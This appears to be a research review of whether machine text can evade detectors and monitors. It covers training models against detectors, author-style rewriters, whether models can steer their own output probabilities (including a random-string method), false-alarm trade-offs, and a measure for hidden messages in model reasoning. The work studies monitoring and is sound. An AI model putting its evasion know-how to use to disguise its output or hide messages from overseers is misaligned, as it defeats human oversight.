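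In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 to prefer human news articles and scientific abstracts to their own. The training cut the F1 score of the detector Binoculars on Llama's news articles from 0.99 to 0.33. In a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts, a detector that gives every text the same label scores 0.33, so Binoculars was probably labelling nearly everything human. The F1 score doesn't show whether Binoculars placed the machine texts within the human range or above it, where an upper threshold could have caught them.

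But the text still differed from human writing overall. Pedrotti and colleagues compared human and machine news articles on a large set of linguistic features using Pillai's trace, a statistic that runs here from 0 to 1 and is higher when two groups are easier to separate. It was 0.763 for the original Llama and 0.764 for the version that fooled Binoculars most thoroughly. It was lower, at 0.714, for a second version trained on examples that differed most in ten features that help distinguish human from machine text. In that version, nine of the 18 features listed in the paper moved closer to human values and nine moved further away. For instance, variety of vocabulary over 100-word stretches came to match human articles closely, while average word length became less similar.

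A classifier that Pedrotti and colleagues trained on the same kinds of text often detected the remaining differences. Its F1 score on Llama's news articles fell from 1.00 to about 0.5, but in the other three combinations of model and subject it stayed at 0.92 or higher, even after the models had a second round of training. The models' training gave no information about which differences a new detector would use.

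The objection to "human" as a target is weaker when a model learns directly from many people's texts, because it can learn their variety as well as their average. The best evidence for this is *When Detection Fails*, which trained four chat models on up to 2,000 tweets about random subjects, without using a detector. Before training, GPT-4o used emojis far more than people do, a difference of 0.92 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training cut this to 0.05, but the model went from using too many hashtags to using too few. In an online study with 250 participants, readers told the trained GPT-4o's tweets from human ones with 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Off-the-shelf detectors also did badly, but the study didn't test a style detector or pool several tweets from one source.

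Other researchers had less success with social media. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write one-sentence replies in place of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. The researchers tried sample texts, descriptions of the user and further training, but a classifier still recognized the replies with 70–80% accuracy. Further training didn't make the replies more human, and a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than much smaller ones. When the researchers generated 20 replies and kept the one the classifier rated most human, that reply was less like what the real user had written.

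Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the detectors. Pagan and colleagues trained their classifier on output from the same models it had to detect, which someone defending a platform against a private model couldn't do. The classifier's accuracy is also high for a single sentence, and pooling several replies from one account would probably raise it.

### A rewriter aimed at one person

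To test their own argument, Rivera Soto and colleagues built a system that uses samples of a person's writing to rewrite machine text in that person's style, while avoiding the signs detectors look for. They ran nine detectors on rewritten Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and blog excerpts, and reported the best detector's result in each test. On single documents, even the best detector did little better than chance, so the detectors based on style failed too.

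Detection recovered when Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged scores over several documents, as the theory of pooled samples predicts. On Reddit, the rewriter's text evaded detection up to about 50 documents, while text from a model trained only against Fast-DetectGPT was detectable with five. On blogs, five documents were enough to detect the rewriter's text, which they attribute to the rewriter's training on informal Reddit comments. If the inverse-square rule holds here, the remaining difference from human text was about three times as large on blogs as on Reddit.

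They repeated the test with text from three newer models. These are the best detector's scores on blog excerpts, again on the stricter version of AUROC:

| Documents pooled | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.907 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.868 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

If the scores follow the usual convention for this measure, where 0.5 is chance, a score of 0.590 means the detector caught about 18% of the rewritten texts, averaged over those low false positive rates. With five documents, it caught about 74%. With ten documents, the score reached only 0.68 on Reddit and 0.62 on Amazon.

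The numbers of documents may be too optimistic for a platform judging accounts. The human Reddit comments came from 12,000 people, one comment each, so a pool of human documents must have mixed many writers, whose individual quirks would largely have canceled out. In a real account, one person wrote everything, so that person's quirks would add up and could cause false alarms. A defender also can't know in advance which of nine detectors will do best.

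Text disguised this way may be caught by the other kind of perplexity monitor, which flags text that is too surprising. In one example, a Reddit comment by a Mistral model had a perplexity of 19 under GPT-2 XL. The rewritten version, which opens with "Lol yea it was killing me", had one of 139. A perplexity that high would be unremarkable on a forum, but a monitor might flag it among business letters.

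The quality of the writing is also uncertain. The rewritten texts averaged 0.85 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to the originals, but no human readers rated them, and the published samples include misspellings and a reflective blog post entirely in capitals. On student essays, the best detector scored only 0.53 on one paragraph and 0.74 on five against the more successful of two versions. Pooling the paragraphs of a single essay therefore helps a teacher somewhat, but not enough for a confident accusation.

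### Asking a model to imitate someone

Most people who want a model to write like a particular person give it samples and ask. This didn't work against the style detector in tests by Rivera Soto and colleagues. When GPT-4o mini rewrote texts in the style of a given author, the detector's AUROC stayed at 0.98.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could imitate about 400 ordinary writers of news, emails, blogs and forum posts. The model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to say. A second program then checked whether the imitation and the person's real text appeared to have the same author. It matched about 95–97% of the imitated news articles and emails to the person, 50–66% of the forum posts and only 17–21% of the blog posts.

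The high figure for news is weak evidence of imitation. Four of the models wrote articles from the summary without seeing any samples, and the program still accepted 93–94% of them. Journalists tend to write about the same subjects repeatedly, so the program may have been recognizing the topic. Samples helped much more with emails, raising acceptance from about 85% to 96%. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

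The imitations didn't look human either. GPTZero labeled less than 1% of GPT-4o's imitations as human in three of the four categories, and 17% in the fourth, emails. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 54% of its emails labeled as human. But Wang and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0, and ordinary settings might have produced somewhat better disguises.

This is still difficult for newer models. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* tested six models on imitating 100 product reviewers, chosen because their own reviews were unusually consistent. The study measured the distance between the reviews' style vectors. Two reviews by the same person were typically 0.20 apart, and two by different people 0.37. An imitation counted as successful if it came within 0.26 of the real reviews.

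| Model | Average distance from the real author | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |

Writing by GPT 5.2, DeepSeek and Grok resembled the imitated person's less than a random stranger's would. Gemini did best, largely by copying from the samples. Each of its two sets of 200 reviews repeated about 700 sample sentences word for word, while two halves of the authors' own reviews shared only 58 sentences. Telling Gemini not to copy hardly helped. A monitor that had the samples could find such copying with a simple text search.

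The most consistent writers were generally the easiest to imitate, but an unusual style made no reliable difference. A classifier trained to sort the reviews by source still recognized more than 95% of the human ones, although it often mistook Gemini's for human.

### Training on one author's books

Detectors flagged a model's text much less often after further training on an author's work. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Each copy wrote one passage of up to 450 words from a detailed description of its content. Pangram flagged 3% of these passages as AI-written, compared with 97% of those that ordinary chatbots wrote from a long prompt with 20 samples. GPTZero flagged none, compared with 91%. Neither detector flagged any of the human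 passages.

The disguise didn't lower the quality of the writing. Graduates and students of leading creative writing programs compared the passages with imitations by other writers from such programs, without knowing which were which. They were about 74% likely to choose the trained model's passage as closer to the author's style and 58% likely to choose it as better written. They had strongly preferred the human imitations when the model was only prompted. Training removed many of the features that marked the text as AI-written, including a high density of clichés.

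These results rest on 30 passages, so Pangram's 3% is a single passage, and its true rate on such passages could plausibly be above 10%. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't use a style detector or test several passages by the same trained model. Most people have written far less than a novelist's collected works, although having more text to train on didn't noticeably improve the results among these authors.

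How a model learns to imitate a target seems to matter at least as much as whether the target is a specific author or humans in general. The prompting studies aimed at specific authors and mostly failed, while the models trained on random tweets imitated no particular author and fooled both readers and standard detectors. A specific author may still be a better target, because the contraction example shows why it should be and the rewriter beat style detectors that general training couldn't. No study has yet trained the same model both ways, on one person's writing and on a mixture of many people's, and compared the results with the same detectors.

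If a model is trained to imitate a specific writer, a student's essay may pass as human but look nothing like the student's earlier work. To get past a teacher who has kept that work, the model would have to imitate the student.

Researchers only prompted the newest models in these studies, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, and the models they trained were small or, like GPT-4o, old. A decisive experiment would train current frontier models to imitate one person each, have each model write a hundred or more documents, and compare each collection with one written by a single real person. The detectors, including style detectors, should not be used in the training, and together they should flag no more than 1% of the real people. If detecting the imitations took hundreds of documents, training would defeat most monitors in practice, because few ever receive that many from one source. If ten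 were enough, platforms and AI developers could still catch a trained model, but a teacher with one essay could not.

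## Can a model control its own output probabilities?

A model trained to evade a detector needs no information about detection, because the training has already changed how it writes. Without that training, and with nobody adjusting the sampler or rewriting the text, the model would have to disguise its text while writing it. Researchers have tested parts of this ability, mostly by asking models to answer at random with stated probabilities. Models do badly when they answer directly, and much better when they first write something random and derive an answer from it.

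### What an unaided disguise requires

The model would need to estimate how predictable its words are to the monitor's scoring model, which it may not be able to access. It would also have to choose words that give the finished text the right statistics. If its usual text averages 2 bits of surprisal per token and the monitor treats about 3 as normal, it has to raise the average by about 1 bit without overshooting, while keeping the text coherent.

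The variation between texts has to look normal too. Suppose ordinary writers open 30% of their messages with a greeting. A chatbot usually can't see its other conversations, so it can't keep count. In each conversation it has to give the greeting a probability of 0.3 and leave the draw to the sampler. It would have to do this for many features at once, over many texts, while also answering the user's question. (Researchers also evaluate whether models can hide messages in their own output, which takes similar control over word choice and a code that the reader knows.)

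### Asking for a biased coin

The greeting is in effect a biased coin, and Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, tested whether eight models could simulate one. In each separate call, they asked the model to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. All eight models answered "0" almost every time when the stated probability of "1" was below 50%, and "1" almost every time when it was above. At 45%, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. Raising its temperature to 2, the highest setting available, made almost no difference.

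Asking for several draws in one answer brought the average closer to the target but made the results too regular. When five models had to give ten draws with a 15% chance of "1", four of them usually produced exactly one "1". Truly random draws would contain exactly one "1" only about 35% of the time, and three or more about 18% of the time. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models trained to be assistants. Their most common random sequence contains no repetitions, which resembles the gambler's fallacy.

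Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, showed how someone could exploit this weakness. They told three Gemini models to protect four servers by inspecting one per call, each with equal probability, and made 1,024 calls. An attacker who knows how often a model inspects each server will attack the one it inspects least, and would succeed 75% of the time if the inspections were perfectly random. The attacker's success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so each of the last two almost never inspected one of the servers.

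The broadest test is *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026). Its 448 tasks include drawing from named distributions, predicting the output of programs that use random numbers, and shuffling short lists. A statistical test compares the model's draws with correct ones. The threshold is lenient, since a model fails a task only if correct draws would look as unusual as its own less than once in 10,000 times. A true random number generator passes every task.

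| Model | Tasks passed with 10 draws | 20 draws | 50 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 89% | 77% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 74% | 42% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 63% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 34% | 9% | 5% |

Most models pass most tasks when tested on ten draws, because so few draws reveal little, but even the best model fails two-thirds of the tasks when tested on 100. A monitor that pools texts from one source would have the same advantage over a model that relied on direct draws. Newer models don't do consistently better. GPT-5.4, for example, scored lower than the much older GPT-4o.

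### Correct descriptions and wrong draws

The models fail even when they understand the request. Yang and Zhang gave five models a genetics problem in which the best policy was to choose gene A 40% of the time. All five worked this out and then almost never chose A.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. Across five tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 for samples and 0.03 for descriptions. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls. When the request ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

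The sampler can't correct this, because the probabilities it receives are already wrong. On some tasks, the log-probability of GPT-4o's most likely answer was more than 14 nats above that of the next one, making it over a million times as likely. Turning that into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

A likely explanation is that training rewards a model for confidently giving the best answer. This suits describing a distribution, which has one correct answer, but when the model has to draw from the distribution, it treats the likelier option as the best answer. Comparisons between base models and assistants support this. Jang and colleagues followed an open model, OLMo-2, through its training and found that the average distance from the target rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after the three later stages. Extra pretraining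 on computer code did not cause a similar rise in another model, Qwen2.5. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit, it put 66% of the probability on one digit, while its base version gave every digit between 5% and 14%. The training that gives chatbot text its recognizable habits therefore also seems to weaken a chatbot's control over its output probabilities, which it would need to hide those habits.

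More training can restore some of that control. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, started with a small Qwen model that gave heads a probability of 68% when the prompt called for 0.5%. They rewarded answers the model gave too rarely and penalized those it gave too often. After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, the probability of heads fell to 4%. The model's error also fell by 36% on types of distribution it hadn't seen in training.

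In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues trained 12 models on random numbers, which typically cut the models' errors by half to three quarters. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, though some became worse at arithmetic. Neither team trained a model to match the statistics of whole paragraphs, which Arabi and colleagues call an important next step.

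### Writing a random string first

The best evidence that models can control their choices without further training comes from Misaki and Akiba's *String Seed of Thought* (2025). They told models to write a random string and then use it to choose. For a coin with a 30% chance of heads, a model might write "k7Qx", add up the standard numerical codes of the four characters to get 363, and divide by 10, which leaves a remainder of 3. Remainders of 0, 1 or 2 mean heads and the rest mean tails, so the model chooses tails.

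The randomness still comes from the sampler, which draws every character of the string. No single character is perfectly random, but their biases largely cancel when the model combines them. For example, if each character independently has an even code 80% of the time, the sum of ten codes is even 50.3% of the time.

Misaki and Akiba measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that is zero when two distributions match. The table gives it in thousandths, based on sets of 100 draws:

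| Model | 30/70 coin, direct | 30/70 coin, with string | Nine options, direct | Nine options, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117 | 9.6 | 290 | 34 |
| o4-mini-high | 86 | 13 | 62 | 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2.5 | 261 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 1.5 | 138 | 18 |
| Random number generator | 1.9 | | 14 | |

GPT-4o always answered tails on the coin, which gives a score of 117. With the string, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 came close to a real random number generator.

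These results seem to conflict with those of other studies. Jang and colleagues also had GPT-4o work through a sampling procedure step by step, but its average distance from the target only fell from 0.52 to 0.48. Gu and colleagues found that models favored certain seeds when they had to choose their own. The results probably differ because of what the models wrote down. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o name a random number, such as 42, which is a single, heavily biased choice, while a string combines many smaller choices.

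The studies agree that models sample better when someone else supplies the randomness. Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters could turn a random number from the prompt into correct draws from both a uniform distribution and a bell curve. Misaki and Akiba got better results when they gave DeepSeek-R1 a new random string with each request. A model that can run programs can also use them to generate random numbers, but Gu and colleagues found that these programs may produce the same number every time unless the model varies the seed.

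Models can therefore use reasoning to compensate for their poor direct draws, but they don't seem to find the method reliably by themselves. When Abaskohi and colleagues switched on reasoning in four models without suggesting a method, the share of tasks passed with 100 draws rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. Misaki and Akiba report that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often can't carry out the calculation. The method also leaves a string of random characters in the model's reasoning, which an operator who reads the reasoning could see and an anomaly filter that scores it might flag.

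### Does a model know how predictable its words are?

A coin-flip request includes the target probabilities, but a model trying to adjust its perplexity would have to estimate how probable each word is. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) came closest to testing this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They gave 21 open models the start of a text and two possible next words, asked which was the better continuation, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models actually assigned.

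If a model had access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, even in the largest models. In a similar experiment on grammar, the correlation between models' answers and the probabilities they assigned never exceeded 0.25.

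A model may not gain much from privileged access to its own probabilities if the monitor scores text with a different model. A general sense of which words are predictable would help more. The larger models in the study had this sense, since they nearly always preferred the real next word in passages from Wikipedia and the news. But picking the more likely of two words is much easier than judging whether a word carries 3 bits of surprisal or 6. The models also had to answer without reasoning first.

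Models have some of the information they would need to control their output probabilities. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models trained as assistants keep an internal record of how surprising the latest token was, and that this record affects how uncertain they are about the next one. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats per token on its own answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Part of that difference comes from the subject and the chat format, but each of the five large models compared was also more certain when reading its own answers than when reading another model's answers to the same questions.

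This adjustment happens automatically, and the study doesn't show that a model can use it to reach a chosen perplexity. The figure of 0.02 also shows that an assistant would have to depart far from its usual behavior. At half the positions in its own answers, one token has nearly all the probability, which leaves the sampler almost no alternatives.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a model can estimate or steer the perplexity of its own prose. The closest recent work is narrower. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), an introspection benchmark, tests whether models can predict the first, second or third word of an answer they haven't yet written, or the probabilities they would give to two actions after reasoning about a dilemma.

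### From coin flips to paragraphs

Simulating coin flips is in some ways harder than disguising a text. A perplexity monitor given a single text checks whether an average over hundreds of tokens falls within a range, which has to be wide because normal texts vary. The model therefore doesn't have to give any particular word a probability of exactly 0.3. Some variety also comes from the requests themselves, since different requests produce different texts.

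Ordinary instructions can greatly shift the average probability of a model's text. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* compared text that OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct wrote by continuing a human passage with text it wrote when given the same passage and instructions. Existing detectors did far worse on the text written with instructions. This is evidence that prompts change the statistics of free text, but the model wasn't trying to avoid detection, so it doesn't show that a model can aim for a particular value.

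In other ways, a coin flip is much easier than writing a paragraph. It has two options, a stated target and no other task. In a paragraph, each word changes the probabilities of the words after it, and the model has to keep the meaning intact. If models can't hit a stated 30% on one word, they are unlikely to match dozens of frequencies at once without a calculation for each. The coin-flip results are therefore strong evidence that a model can't match a chatbot's normal output exactly by direct choice, which is the goal in steganography. They are weaker evidence about whether a model can make its text sound somewhat less predictable.

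A model that aims for 3 bits per token and averages 2.75 might pass with any single text, but a monitor that pooled 100 of them would probably detect the shortfall. A model that hit 3 bits every time would also fail, because its texts would vary too little, like the sets of ten draws that nearly always contained a single "1".

The developers of the newest models tested have since released stronger ones. Better reasoning may help those models compute their choices, but the results so far give no reason to expect them to sample more accurately without computing the choice first.

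An AI developer could settle most of this with an experiment on whole texts. It would first ask current frontier models to estimate the perplexity of passages, including their own, under a named scoring model. It would then give them ordinary writing tasks with a target perplexity and collect at least 100 answers from separate conversations, with reasoning switched on for half of them and no outside tools. Graders who didn't know the targets would judge whether the answers were still good. The developer would score the texts, first singly and then in groups, with the named model and with a second one that the tested models knew nothing about. If single texts hit the target but groups of 20 stood out, a developer monitoring its own model could still detect the disguise. If whole groups passed under both scoring models and the answers stayed good, a monitor that relied on perplexity alone would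 give little protection against a model that tried to evade it.

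## How far can a monitor tighten before false alarms defeat it?

An operator who suspects a disguise can set the monitor to flag text on weaker evidence. This causes more false alarms, and how many more depends on how much normal text resembles the disguised text.

Suppose the scores of human texts follow a bell curve, and a chatbot's ordinary texts center three standard deviations below the human average. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts catches 75% of the chatbot's. If a disguise raises the chatbot's average to one standard deviation below the human average, the same threshold catches only 9%. To catch 75% again, the operator has to flag 37% of human texts.

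### How many flags are correct

Most flags can be wrong even without a disguise, because machine text may be rare. In Schnell's example, where 1% of 10,000 essays are machine-written, only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are correct. In general, if a share π of the texts are machine-written, and the detector flags a share β of those and a share α of the human texts, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

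For 95% of the flags to be correct in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only five of the 9,900 human essays, a false positive rate of about 0.05%.

A disguise makes the problem worse whether or not the operator responds. With the bell curves above and the same 10,000 texts, the results would be:

| Situation | Machine texts caught, of 100 | Human texts flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are correct |
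|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 75 | 99 | 43% |
| Disguise, same threshold | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Disguise, stricter monitor | 75 | about 3,680 | 2% |

A platform might still use the stricter monitor to choose accounts for a cheap second check. A school couldn't use it to accuse anyone.

### Learners of English

False alarms also fall more heavily on some writers than on others. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of them, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average for the TOEFL essays fell to 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose to about 57%, though these weren't entirely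 false alarms because ChatGPT had reworded the text.

The study also tested whether rewording could disguise machine text. ChatGPT wrote 31 college application essays, and the most successful detector caught all of them. After ChatGPT rewrote the essays in more literary language, no detector caught more than 13%. The detectors therefore flagged learners of English far more often than they caught reworded machine text. Making the detectors stricter would have caught more of the machine essays but also flagged more of the learners.

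Requiring all seven detectors to agree would still have falsely flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays. If the detectors' errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three at most. The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, so the detectors were probably reacting to the same predictable wording.

These results are old, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. The samples were also small, and the two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as language. Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its own false positive rate differed significantly between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). But *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems labeled essays by learners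 of English as machine-written more often than other essays.

### A detector for one examination

In *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment* (2024), Jiang and colleagues found no evidence of such bias against non-native writers. They work at ETS, which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test many American graduate schools use for admissions. They trained detectors on GRE essays, using perplexity and other features of the language, and the detectors were close to 100% accurate.

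The two studies don't contradict each other. Liang and colleagues tested general-purpose detectors on writing from outside sources, while Jiang and colleagues had a large supply of human essays from the very test they wanted to monitor. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, explains why such a test is easier to monitor. Everyone answers the same few questions, under supervision and within the same time limit, so human essays vary less and the operator can measure false alarms directly. (Hao is a co-author of the GRE study.)

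A specialized detector still needs regular retraining. Hao trained a separate detector on GRE essays by each of seven OpenAI models, using perplexity scores from GPT-2. Detectors trained on older models such as GPT-4o recognized essays by other older models well but generally did poorly on those by o4-mini and GPT-5. A detector trained on essays from all seven models did very well on each. But the test included only 100 human essays, too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

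### Thresholds for unfamiliar writing

Most operators don't have thousands of human texts that match the ones they will monitor. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested ready-made detectors on unfamiliar writing. They used documents that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing company before ChatGPT existed, along with the versions that human editors returned. Humans had written and edited all of these texts, so every flag was a false alarm. One of the researchers works for the editing company.

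| Detector | Original documents flagged | Edited documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The extreme figures reflect the threshold more than the detectors. Park and colleagues converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied one fixed threshold to every detector. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that, on one collection of human texts, moving the threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 cut the false positive rate from 47.3% to 1.7% for Fast-DetectGPT and from 100% to 0.05% for GLTR, a detector that uses the rank of each token. Binoculars had a near-perfect result in Park and colleagues' test, but they included no machine texts, so nobody can tell how many it would have caught at that threshold.

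The effect of editing is more informative because the author and content stayed the same. Fast-DetectGPT flagged more of the documents after professional editing, even though the editing made the English more like a native speaker's. Correcting errors probably makes a text more predictable, whereas ChatGPT had made the TOEFL essays less predictable by enriching their vocabulary. An operator therefore can't protect non-native writers by telling them to have their English corrected.

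A threshold that works on one collection may fail on another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its thresholds to flag 1% of human text in standard benchmarks, but the false positive rates on real web pages were higher. Part of the increase may come from the method, which counted every flagged page in the control sample as an error. The errors also clustered by website, probably because the detector reacted to page templates. Pooling pages from one such site would therefore make an operator more confident in a false alarm.

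In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose that institutions decide how many false accusations they can tolerate, then compare detectors at that limit. Chicago Booth reports that three commercial detectors wrongly flagged less than 1% of human-written texts in their tests, which covered six everyday kinds of writing, including news and product reviews. Only Pangram met a limit of 0.5% without losing accuracy. At that rate, Schnell's imaginary school would still wrongly flag about 50 essays, so at best two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

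Adjusting the threshold can't settle a dispute over what counts as machine writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and on versions that a language model had rewritten. At every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, Pangram flagged about 15% of the originals and 80% of the lightly edited versions. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 mainly increased the share of all rewritten abstracts that it missed, from 10.5% to 13.5%. Some of the scientists had probably used AI to write their originals, so some of the flags on originals may be correct. Whether flags on the lightly edited abstracts are false alarms depends on what help the journal or university allows.

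### One threshold for many kinds of writer

Garland argues that no improvement in detectors can remove the conflict between catching machine text and protecting every writer. The proof applies the two-distribution theorem to each writer separately. If M is the distribution of machine text, p_w that of writer w's texts, and TV the total variation distance between them, then

$$\alpha_w \ge \beta - \mathrm{TV}(p_w, M)$$

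where β is the share of machine texts that the detector catches and α_w the share of writer w's own texts that it flags.

Now suppose that a share π of writers are within a distance δ of the machine. Each of them has a false positive rate of at least β − δ, and the rate for everyone else can't be below zero. The average over all writers is therefore at least

$$\bar{\alpha} \ge \pi(\beta - \delta)$$

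Garland's minimum of 7.5% of honest essays comes from this formula. If the operator instead guarantees every writer a false positive rate of at most α₀, the first inequality limits detection to

$$\beta \le \alpha_0 + \delta^*$$

where δ* is the distance of the writer closest to the machine. Garland's 6% limit on detection is an example.

The same bound holds for a group, such as students of one subject, if p_w stands for the group's pooled writing. For example, if the TV distance between the group's writing and the machine's is 0.6, a detector that catches 90% of machine text must flag at least 30% of the group's essays.

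The algebra is sound, but its importance depends on distances that nobody has measured. Garland suggests that they may be small for many non-native writers, partly because the seven detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays. That figure shows only that those detectors confused the essays with AI text. A better detector might separate them, as Garland acknowledges when discussing how to estimate the distances. The GRE study suggests that the distances may be large. If a detector catches 99% of ChatGPT's essays and flags 1% of those by non-native writers, the distance between the two is at least 0.98, and the minimum false alarm rate that the bound implies for that group is close to zero.

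The result becomes more serious when someone disguises the text, because they can choose whom to imitate. Suppose a model learns to write like a group that makes up 2% of a platform's users, and gets within a TV distance of 0.1 of that group's writing. A monitor that catches 80% of the model's texts must then flag at least 70% of the group's texts. At 70%, this adds only 1.4 percentage points to the platform's overall false positive rate, so the operator might not notice that the monitor was harming this group.

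Garland recommends testing a detector on confirmed human writing from each group and for each type of assignment, and using it only where it passes. Separate thresholds can protect a group from false alarms, but they don't make its writing easier to distinguish from disguised text. If the group's writing is within 0.1 of the disguised text and the operator allows 1% false alarms, the monitor will catch at most 11% of the disguised texts it judges by that group's threshold.

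### What counts as normal text

An authorship detector has no single distribution of human writing to compare a text against. Schnell points out that a child taking an exam, a novelist revising a paragraph and a scientist writing in a second language don't produce text from one stable distribution. People also change how they write as they use AI tools, so a sample of human writing goes out of date.

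A developer that monitors its own model avoids this problem, because a trusted copy of the model can supply as much normal output as the developer needs. False alarms also do less harm, because nobody is accused and a machine can check each one by replaying the answer. If the model produces 10 million answers a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.01% of them, the machine has 1,000 false alarms to check each day.

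This advantage disappears when the developer wants to know whether a model hides messages in its reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer. The developer can collect any amount of reasoning but doesn't know which samples are free of hidden messages. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) call this circular because the developer must already be able to recognize harmful reasoning to build a reference distribution of harmless reasoning. If the model routinely hides messages, its usual output will include them, and the monitor will treat them as normal.

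Another model's reasoning isn't a reliable substitute, because normal reasoning differs widely between models and training methods. For example, OpenAI's o3 sometimes used strange words in its reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues write that it is unclear whether these were a code or a harmless habit. A monitor that flagged every strange word could raise many false alarms and still miss a message in ordinary prose.

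### Measuring a message by its usefulness

Anwar and colleagues propose to measure what a reader can do with the text instead of how unusual it looks. They compare two readers. The Receiver may know the code, and in the case of hidden reasoning it is the same model that wrote the text. The Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt a task with and without the text, and the benefit I to each reader is the improvement in its best achievable score U:

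$$I = U(\text{with the text}) - U(\text{without the text})$$

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two benefits, and dividing it by the Receiver's benefit gives a normalized version:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{Receiver}} - I_{\text{Sentinel}}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{Sentinel}}}{I_{\text{Receiver}}}$$

Suppose both readers answer 40% of the questions correctly without the text. With it, the Receiver gets 90% right and the Sentinel 50%. The benefits are 50 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 40 points. Dividing that by the Receiver's benefit gives a normalized gap of 0.8, which means 80% of the text's benefit to the Receiver is unavailable to the Sentinel. The calculation needs no sample of message-free text, and in principle it works even if the hidden message leaves the text's statistics unchanged.

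Current models aren't good at hiding their reasoning, so the researchers simulated hidden reasoning. They first gave the Receiver plain reasoning and the Sentinel a copy with some words scrambled by a simple letter code. With the same model in both roles, the normalized gap rose from 0 with no words scrambled to 1 with all words scrambled.

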